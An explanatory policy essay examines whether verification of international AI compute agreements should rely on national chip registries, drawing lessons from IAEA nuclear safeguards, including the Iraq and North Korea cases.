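# Should the Verification of AI Agreements Rest on Governments' Own Accounts of Computing Power?

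## What would it mean for AI verification to rest on national accounting?

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate come under no oversight. But most proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence include verification, because the states concerned distrust each other and a secret breach could give one of them a lasting lead. Most of the proposals would check compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

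Under national accounting, each state keeps the official record of the controlled items on its territory and reports it to others. For AI, the record would be a national compute registry, a state-run list of AI chips with their number, owners and locations. Nuclear inspection already works this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, starts from accounts that the inspected state keeps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, treats chip registries as the counterpart of those nuclear accounts.

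### Why agreements count compute

An AI model acquires most of its abilities in training, when chips adjust the model's internal numbers over and over against enormous quantities of data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total follows from simple multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

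Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Suppose that an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a long run, roughly 40 per cent of its peak. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest training run it lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the assumed rate, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months for that run, and 10,000 would need about four years. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, so a developer who wants to train on that scale needs more than 50,000 such chips, and has to house, power and cool them.

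Even smaller projects need a lot of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. At the other end of the range, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power consumption of such sites to that of small cities, and the group tracks their construction through satellite images and permits.

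The chips are also hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Verifiers can't track code and trained models through a few suppliers in this way, because both fit on storage drives and anyone who holds them can copy them.

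Governments worry about what AI models can do, and compute is still a stand-in for that. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, defends monitoring compute in the near term because a large training run requires chips, power and coordination, and so leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he does not expect this to last, because developers can now add capabilities without a new training run by giving a model more computing time when it answers.

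Growth in data centres also makes any fixed limit less effective over time. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta had the capacity for 23 runs of that size every month.

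The proposals also disagree on where the limit should lie. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them, four of which would forbid training runs above a specified amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 operations. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition and would use chip tracking to verify the limits. The highest limit is 10^27. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute allowed under the lowest limit, but would have been legal under the highest. The choice matters for verification because a lower limit brings much smaller clusters under the rules, and someone has to keep count of them.

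### True accounts and full accounts

A declaration is the formal report a state makes under an agreement about what it holds or does. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare.

A pizzeria owner could report every card payment to the tax office and leave out the cash, which makes up half the year's takings. A tax inspector comparing the return with the bank statements would find no mistake, because every line is true. To discover the missing cash, the inspector would need a figure from another source, such as flour bills that imply twice as many pizzas as the owner reported selling.

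A government could declare ten data centres, each with the right number of chips, and leave out an eleventh. Factory sales records or satellite images might reveal the omission, as flour bills can reveal a pizzeria owner's undeclared sales.

Nuclear inspectors use the same two terms. In IAEA training material, checking correctness gives assurance that states have not diverted declared nuclear material, and checking completeness gives assurance that no undeclared material exists. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state has not declared although its agreement requires it to. An exempt item therefore does not make an account incomplete, however dangerous the item may be. In a compute agreement, the threshold and the list of covered chips would determine what a state has to declare.

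A national account can be incomplete in two ways, which Baker and colleagues treat as separate problems. An operator may do undeclared work on known chips, or a state may own chips that nobody else knows about. Arithmetic helps to detect undeclared work. At the rate assumed above, a site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 operations in a month. If its declared jobs add up to a third of that, the operator has to show that the remaining capacity was idle or used for something permitted. This check can't reveal a site that is missing from the list, because the figures for the declared sites add up without it.

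Completeness is much harder to establish because even a hundred clean inspections can't prove that no hidden cluster exists. There could still be one in a building no one has inspected, and finding it would be enough to refute the claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the basic difficulties of checking AI agreements. The IAEA accepts the same limit in nuclear safeguards, where it rules out absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance.

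### Three foundations for the evidence

Early work sorted the options by access. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, described ten methods in three classes:

- National technical means, which a state can use without the suspect's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Access-dependent methods, for which the suspected state must open its doors: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
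- Hardware-dependent methods, which need rules about how manufacturers build chips: location tracking, and chips that report forbidden uses.

They gave an example of evasion for each of the ten methods, from underground data centres to shell companies. The ten do not include a government's own register, which is instead what inspectors test when they compare the identifiers on chips with the declared inventory. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, offer a newer classification based on the type of check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and regard the three as complementary.

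To judge national accounting, it helps to ask where the evidence for verification comes from. The main possible sources are state registries with outside checks, direct international monitoring, and hardware-enabled mechanisms.

With a state registry, companies report their chips to a ministry, which compiles the reports and sends a declaration abroad. The evidence therefore comes from the state being inspected. A company can deceive its government, but the more serious risk is that the government falsifies the declaration, perhaps with the company's help, since it controls the compilation and the people who do it. A state can keep the register without anyone else's consent, but outsiders need permission to enter the buildings and check the register against the actual chips.

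Direct international monitoring means observation by an international or joint body with its own staff and instruments. Its inspectors might count chips, read serial numbers, and install cameras or power meters. The host government no longer produces the figures, but it can still influence what the inspectors see, for example through the concealed hardware and doctored logs that Wasil and colleagues mention. The body's staff could also make errors or favour one side, so both parties have to trust the people who collect the evidence. The arrangement lasts only as long as the host consents, since a government that changes its mind can refuse the inspectors entry.

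A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or on an AI chip that reports or restricts where or how someone uses it. The reports would be attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements by a device about its identity, software or activity. The chip signs each statement with a secret key, and a recipient with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from a device holding the secret key and has not been altered. Anyone who extracts the secret key can forge statements, and MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 study warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking a chip's location. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to advanced AI development.) A dishonest manufacturer could also build in a weakness. The countries that design and make the chips must consent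 early, and chips already in use pose a separate problem because they lack the mechanism.

National technical means, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites, lie outside all of these. A suspicious government will use them whatever the treaty's terms.

### The reference agreement

Comparing these foundations requires a concrete agreement to verify, and the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, do not yet have one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but this does not require either of them to declare training runs.

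Daley proposes a hypothetical agreement and calls it deliberately demanding. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, every training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips. Any other run above that threshold would be forbidden. Both countries could still train larger models, and each would gain warning of the other's progress. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both would value that warning more than the chance to surprise the other.

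National law would oblige laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later alteration leaves a trace. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive narrowly specified records or reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. It could not enter data centres at will, but when the evidence suggested a breach, it could request managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

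These terms do not specify how the secretariat gets authentic records, and the foundations differ on this point. The records could pass through an American or a Chinese ministry, the secretariat's own staff could collect them on site, or the chips could sign them. Tamper-evidence alone cannot ensure that records are authentic, because it reveals changes made after a record is created but not whether the operator's original figure was false.

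### Four tests, and two questions to keep apart

Each arrangement has to do well on four counts. The first is its power to catch a cheating state, which depends on how large a hidden training run it would detect, with what probability and how soon. Timing matters as much as probability. Daley notes that if a state is caught only after it has trained and copied the model, the other side gets information but no warning. The second count is cost, which includes inspectors, instruments and possibly replacement chips, as well as who pays for them. The third is sovereignty, or how much control a state gives up over its facilities, its records and the machines it has bought. The fourth is whether Washington and Beijing would accept the arrangement. They may reject even one that works, because the access that proves compliance may also expose secrets.

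Technical studies often cover only the first test. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say that they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Whether states should keep registries is a separate question from whether other states should rely on them. The case for keeping them is easier to make, because a government that does not know where its own large clusters are can hardly enforce a treaty on the companies that run them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and their control scheme would bring in most existing chips through declarations.

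Requiring a government to account for its computing power is different from relying on that account. The United States could insist that China keep a full register of its chips, study every entry, and still judge Chinese compliance on other evidence. Seven of the eight proposals also include on-site inspectors, which suggests that declarations are not meant to be taken on trust. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, AI developers still need external verification even though several national rules already require them to report on their own systems. The need is greater for a government, because no higher authority at home can audit it.

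## Why do nuclear inspectors start from the state's own accounts, and what happened when states cheated?

States under nuclear inspection have kept their own accounts from the beginning. In 1959 the IAEA drew up its first safeguards procedures, for one research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. Two years later its board approved general rules that required each inspected state to keep an agreed set of accounts. These early safeguards covered only particular plants and shipments, so a state could lawfully own other nuclear material that inspectors never saw (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

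Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, every member without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful industry. The nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept such safeguards. The IAEA now had to track uranium and plutonium through whole national industries, and its board set up a Safeguards Committee to work out how.

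### Eighty-two meetings in Vienna

The committee met from June 1970 to March 1971, and nearly 50 countries took part. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), it held 82 meetings and settled every difficult point without a vote. It produced a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. This model became the basis for the safeguards agreements of all NPT members without nuclear weapons.

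Under paragraph 7, the state must establish and maintain a state system of accounting and control (SSAC) covering all its nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings and must make independent measurements and observations to do so. Under paragraph 31, the agency should make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. States also have a reason to run the system well, because the agency bases the frequency of a plant's inspections partly on how promptly the state reports, how closely the state's figures match the agency's and how independent the national accountants are of the plant's operator.

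States disagreed over whether inspectors should take independent measurements. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, records that Japan first wanted the agency to verify only that a state was carrying out its controls, not what those controls had found. A restaurant inspector under the same limits could confirm that the kitchen keeps a temperature log, but could not put a thermometer in the fridge. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on independent measurement, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally agreed with them, and Japan gave way. The West European members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, won a concession that limited inspectors on routine visits to "strategic points" in each plant, which the state and the agency would agree on beforehand.

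Five participants then explained the bargain in the agency's bulletin. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, gave West Germany's view that national accounts would save the IAEA money, because it would only have to verify someone else's findings. They would also keep the treatment of countries inside and outside regional systems roughly equal. Ungerer put most weight on the guarantees against undue interference in industry, which included the strategic points, a ceiling on inspection effort and the state's right to reject a particular inspector. The ceiling for an ordinary reactor was 50 inspector-days a year.

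Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company argued that safeguards should deter governments by making detection likely, and did not need to catch anyone in the act. He therefore wanted them to rely heavily on national findings and statistics, and not to become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued on practical grounds for starting from the state's own accounts. He thought that keeping the accounts itself would take more resources than the IAEA had and intrude too far into the plants. Even that would have been far milder than the American plan of 1946, which called for international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Kratzer also insisted that a finding of no diversion must rest on objective evidence rather than on what the inspected party provides.

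All of them were defending a deal they had just made, and Ungerer and Imai came from countries that would be heavily inspected. Even so, none of them suggested that a government was the most reliable source on its own plutonium. Their reasons were cost, commercial secrecy and fair treatment. Ungerer also believed that several countries could not have ratified the NPT if the talks had failed, and Fischer confirms that Japan and the Euratom states refused to ratify until they knew their exact obligations. National accounts became the basis for inspections largely because the IAEA could afford to check them and the industrial countries would tolerate the arrangement.

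### How the books balance

Nuclear accounting works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The state divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas, each of them a plant or part of a plant, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area. The state passes these changes on to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the material actually present. Any gap between the books and the inventory is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

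MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, begins the year with 600 kg of plutonium. It takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and finds 690 kg at the closing inventory. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 600 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 690 = 10 kg. The missing plutonium might be stuck in the pipework, it might never have existed if someone measured the incoming fuel badly, or the government might have taken it.

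Inspectors check each term of the sum. They compare the state's reports with the plant's records, count and weigh items, and send samples to the agency's own laboratory. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material.

This makes it hard for a government to secretly remove plutonium from a declared plant. It can exaggerate the closing stock, but inspectors measure that stock too. If it invents a shipment, the receiving plant's books have to show the plutonium arriving. It could also borrow material from another plant to fill the gap during an inspection, but the IAEA introduced nationwide checks against this. One false entry tends to require another elsewhere, and inspectors can compare the figures the state has already committed to.

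Measurement error also makes it easier for the government to hide missing plutonium. If the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear weapon. The uncertainty is therefore ten times the amount that inspectors most want to detect, and they cannot conclude anything from the 10 kg in the example.

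Suppose the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the IAEA accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is taken. It should then raise the alarm when material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. A government would have to take twice that amount, about 263 kg, to set off the alarm with 95 per cent probability. A government that took 8 kg would set it off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for one that took nothing.

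Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar result for a real plant. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1990 that yearly accounting at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, with 1 per cent uncertainty, could reliably detect only losses of 246 kg of plutonium or more, which is over 30 significant quantities. More frequent inventories would lower this threshold, since less plutonium would pass through between counts, but the operator has to clear material out of the process for each one.

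Large discrepancies have occurred. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder clung to the equipment, and MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and had brought the figure below 10 kg by late 1996. A 2005 audit of the British site at Sellafield found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Later that year the public learned of a leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant on the site, where spilled solution held an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's material accountants had given a warning before any safety alarm did, but only about eight months after the leak began. The IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity of plutonium within one to three months, depending on its form.

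An international body that kept the accounts with the same instruments would have the same 80 kg uncertainty, so dishonest bookkeeping explains none of it.

### What inspectors did not look for

The text of the model agreement already covered hidden material. Its first two paragraphs oblige the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, and give the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that those safeguards are applied. But Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, conclude that the agency devoted almost all its attention to whether states' declarations were correct and hardly any to whether they were complete. They blame both the detailed procedures in the agreement and the way the agency applied them.

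The IAEA expected that a state making weapons would have secret plants. According to Carlson and colleagues, it assumed that material would move between these and the declared plants, so its inspectors looked for unexplained losses or additions at the declared ones. Before 1991, it had no procedures for detecting a secret programme that exchanged no material with declared plants. Officials believed that inspectors' existing methods would reveal nothing about such a programme. They also thought that searching for hidden plants was politically hopeless, and one text of the period called the idea of inspectors roaming through sovereign states to find them "universally unacceptable". They expected other countries' intelligence services to notice any secret programme and tell the agency.

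The agreement gave the IAEA one way to inspect places outside the usual list. It could ask for a special inspection if it judged that its information was inadequate. The state's consent was required unless the agency's board decided that the matter was essential and urgent. Officials came to regard such a request as a confrontation that required compelling evidence. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government had invited it to clear up what the previous government had done.

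### Iraq's second set of buildings

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for years while it belonged to the NPT, had a full safeguards agreement and received regular inspections. The IAEA discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider rights than the agreement had. They found that Iraq had been designing a weapon and working on several methods of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges.

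Iraq had done some of the work at a site that inspectors visited, the Al Tuwaitha research centre. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there, but elsewhere on the site its scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium into forms suitable for enrichment and tested enrichment equipment. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, and even in the declared facilities they normally went only to the strategic points. Iraq put its larger plants at sites it had not declared at all, such as Al Tarmiya, where it enriched uranium with electromagnets.

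Parts of Iraq's account were true. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. An inspector who checked this imported stock would have found everything in order. Meanwhile, Iraq produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it into the secret programme.

Iraq did not have to report the concentrate from Al Qaim, because full accounting began only at a later stage of processing. It also did not have to report workshops that made centrifuge parts, since they handled no nuclear material. Under the rules of the time, a state could wait to declare a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Several large Iraqi plants were well under construction by the time of the war but had not reached that point, so Iraq could build them without breaking the reporting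 rules. Exporting countries did not have to tell the IAEA about the specialised equipment they sold to Iraq.

Foreign intelligence did not fill these gaps. In the year before the war, governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for the Iraqi centrifuge programme, but gave the IAEA no evidence that pointed to a particular site. At least one of them suspected Al Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt the agency could have acted on that suspicion anyway, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

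### North Korea's first report

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Like every state with a new agreement, North Korea had to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material, and inspectors arrived within months to check it. The report listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a large reprocessing plant. North Korean officials said they had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

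Inspectors sampled the plutonium and swabbed surfaces inside the sealed cabinets where workers had handled it. One form of plutonium decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's analysis showed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel on several occasions, which meant it might have much more plutonium than it admitted.

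North Korea's false report helped expose its cheating. Plutonium traces are expected in a reprocessing plant, so they would not have shown a breach on their own. They became evidence because North Korea had declared only one reprocessing operation and a specific quantity of plutonium. The report also gave inspectors access to Yongbyon, since the agreement let them visit any place where the report indicated nuclear material.

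The United States supplied satellite photographs of two undeclared structures near North Korea's reprocessing plant, which appeared to be disguised stores for radioactive waste. Samples of the waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had made, but the authorities said the sites were military and refused entry. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea rejected it. The board then declared the inspection essential and urgent, the first time it had used that power, and gave North Korea three months to comply. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT.

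The board reported the breach to the Security Council, which could not make North Korea comply either. Talks with the United States eventually led North Korea to freeze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within about a year of the agreement's start, but they never got into the waste stores during the dispute.

The suspect activity was close to declared facilities, which helped the inspectors, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out. If North Korea had reprocessed its fuel at an unknown site, the inspectors might have had no contaminated cabinet to take samples from.

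The IAEA had better conditions in South Africa, where inspectors could go wherever they thought necessary. The country joined the NPT in 1991 after running enrichment plants outside safeguards. Its initial report did not mention that it had built nuclear weapons, which was arguably legal because it had already dismantled them. Inspectors investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where people repaired vehicles, and asked about discrepancies in the inventory. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had made six weapons and invited the agency to verify their destruction. The inspectors' questions contributed to that decision, but the government had already given up its programme and wanted others to believe that it had.

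### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA and its members spent six years repairing the system. The agency made some changes under its existing powers. From 1992 it asked states for design information much earlier, to close the 180-day gap, and it later began taking environmental samples during inspections at declared sites. Other measures needed new consent, so a committee negotiated them between July 1996 and April 1997. The board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each state adds the protocol to its existing agreement.

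The protocol widens both what a state has to report and where inspectors can go. A state must now also declare its uranium mines, waste, exempted material, plans for its nuclear industry, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit every building at the site of a declared facility, which would have let them into the other laboratories at Al Tuwaitha. They can also ask to visit other places in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Carlson and colleagues stress the role of outside information, including satellite images and trade data, which analysts compare with the declarations.

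Under the protocol, the state still submits its accounts, and it must declare more than before. Inspectors can compare each additional declaration with outside evidence. If a state reports no centrifuge workshops but an exporter's records show that it bought hundreds of centrifuge parts, it will have to explain the discrepancy.

Governments negotiated weaker versions of some proposals. In their second volume, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) describe arguments over advance notice, constitutional limits on searches and managed access to sensitive sites. The IAEA had suggested verifying certain imports, but the idea was dropped during the preparations. The final protocol requires regular reports only on exports, and its equipment lists leave out items that also have ordinary industrial uses.

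Lawyers also disagree about how much of this the agency could have demanded without the protocol. Carlson and colleagues quote the IAEA's position that its authority to check completeness comes from the original agreement, and that the protocol supplies better tools. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) argues that the record of the talks supports a different interpretation, noting how much attention the negotiators gave to the need for new legal authority. The dispute matters most for countries that have not accepted the protocol.

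States choose whether to accept the protocol. By May 2020, 136 states had it in force, including 54 of the 63 that had both a full safeguards agreement and nuclear facilities. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. States that have joined can still reject individual inspectors and arrange managed access where secrets are at stake. If a government refuses entry, inspectors cannot force their way in, and the agency must turn again to its board and the Security Council.

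Some members also distrust an agency that uses its own judgement. In 2012 several states objected to the agency's practice of planning inspections around each country's most plausible routes to a weapon. They feared politically motivated conclusions, much as Imai had worried about Big Brother more than forty years earlier. After two years of debate, the members insisted that the agency stay strictly within existing agreements and consult the states concerned.

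Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the system with the protocol in force, while its weaker predecessor repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, but a successful secret programme would not be among the known failures, and it took a war to reveal the Iraqi one. The states that accepted the protocol may also have been those with less to hide. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even with the protocol, inspectors could not be sure of finding every undeclared site.

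### Bad accounts or closed doors?

The IAEA would not have uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme by keeping the country's nuclear accounts itself. Its accountants would have accurately recorded the material in the two reactors and the fuel laboratory at Al Tuwaitha, but they would have known nothing about Al Tarmiya, because nobody would have told them. The programme stayed hidden because inspectors were not allowed to enter the neighbouring buildings, lacked information about the distant sites and had no practical right to visit them.

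The reporting rules also contributed. An honest declaration under the terms then in force could have left out the concentrate from Al Qaim, the equipment workshops and the unfinished plants. The negotiators who decided what states had to declare left this gap, and better access to declared facilities would not have closed it.

Still, reliance on national accounts was partly to blame, because the declaration also determined where inspectors went. The agency's statement for 1986, which Carlson and colleagues reproduce, concluded that nuclear material under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for. This conclusion covered only the listed material, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance about the whole country, and the agency had no procedure that would have corrected that impression. Kratzer's principle, that the judgement must not depend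 on the inspected party's information, held for the quantities in the accounts but not for the list of places to inspect.

North Korea gave a false account and the inspection system caught it, but inspectors could not get the access they needed, and enforcement then failed. The case also shows how much the method depends on cheats making mistakes. North Korea lied about specific details of a building that inspectors could enter and sample. A more careful government would keep its secret programme well away from anything it declares, leaving no error in its accounts to find. Further cases of undeclared nuclear activity later emerged in Iran and Syria.

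Rosenthal and colleagues write that no state has made a significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement. Judging by Lyman's figures, accounting alone could not easily confirm this at the largest plants. But it fits the behaviour of Iraq, which left its declared concentrate untouched and went to great expense to build a separate supply. Checked accounts seem to make declared material unattractive to a cheat, who then has to buy or build a second supply and hide it. This makes cheating easier to detect if someone is looking for it, because a large secret programme leaves more traces than a few missing kilograms.

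A compute agreement that copied only the 1971 arrangement would have the same weakness. Its inspectors could verify every chip in the declared data centres but would have no right to enter an undeclared building nearby. Managed access under the reference agreement would help, but either government could refuse it, as North Korea refused the special inspection. Washington and Beijing would therefore need to decide in advance whether a refusal is a significant breach. Otherwise a government with a hidden cluster could delay inspectors by disputing access until its training run had finished.

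## What could a national register of AI chips prove, and what could a government hide from it?

When North Korea declared a single reprocessing operation, it gave inspectors a specific claim to test. A register of AI chips would give inspectors many such claims, since each entry would commit the government to saying that a particular chip is at a particular address. How useful those claims are depends on what the register must contain and who fills it in.

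### From the factory to the scrapyard

Registration would start at the factory, because few factories make advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number below 20. The manufacturer would give each chip an identity and enter it in the register, and an importing country would make its own entry when the chip arrived. A printed serial number is enough if everyone is honest, but a cheat can copy it onto another chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer a secret key stored in the chip, or a physical quirk of the silicon that identifies it like a fingerprint. Many AI chips already have some identifier of this kind, though perhaps not one that could withstand an attack by a state.

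After that, the register has to track the chip. When a company sells it, the register must record the new owner and location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also recording what the owner says the chip is for. The operator reports moves between buildings, repairs and breakdowns. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would lose about 4,500 a year to failure alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

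Each site would periodically take an inventory of its chips, and the ministry would compare the results with its register before reporting abroad. It could report every chip's serial number and address, or only a total for each site. Totals reveal less about a country's industry, but they also make it easier to hide a missing chip by counting another chip at two sites.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even as it changes hands. CSET was writing about American export controls and suggested a US agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party for the role. Under national accounting, that body would be the government whose compliance is being checked.

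### Three designs for a register

Scher and Thiergart designed their register for rivals checking each other, such as the United States and China, and they assume that cheats would be prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Each country would report its data centres with AI chips, count the chips and keep the list up to date, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample of the listed chips. They rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, although they also say that millions of relevant chips were already in use and that they knew of no central tracking. All their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic.

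*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies sell the best chips only to countries that accept international safeguards on their AI industry, and use a register to track where the chips go. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the register. Later, a chain of custody would make the last registered holder responsible for a missing chip. Belfield thought China would probably not join the inspecting agency. If so, the scheme would produce good records of what the allies sell, but no Chinese declaration to verify.

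The proposal closest to nuclear practice is in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The counterpart to a nuclear plant's itemised list of material is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data centre operator would list its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low because it needs a central authority that can force companies to report, and no such authority exists. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents and shipping information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's consent.

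These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already want verification, whereas Krawec considers what could happen now. Krawec's objection also applies mainly to companies that report straight to an international body. National accounting has an advantage here, since a ministry can use an ordinary law to require companies on its own territory to report. The obstacle is then that the ministry has to send its figures to a rival and let the rival check them.

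### What governments already record

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can see the quantities and end users of exported AI chips in licence applications and export filings. These records show total shipments over the years, but not which chips are in a building today. Exporters generally do not have to keep inventory logs, but certain approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Chip factories also send BIS quarterly reports on some of their customers. BIS does not yet have a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that it create one.

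Congress and the administration have been adding to these duties. In November 2026 negotiators were discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The Act would require security mechanisms for exported chips, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count as one (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In the same month, BIS began to require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

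But all this concerns chips that go abroad. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas needs no export filing, and China would most want to see American clusters declared. A 2023 executive order told companies to notify the government of large computing clusters at home, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

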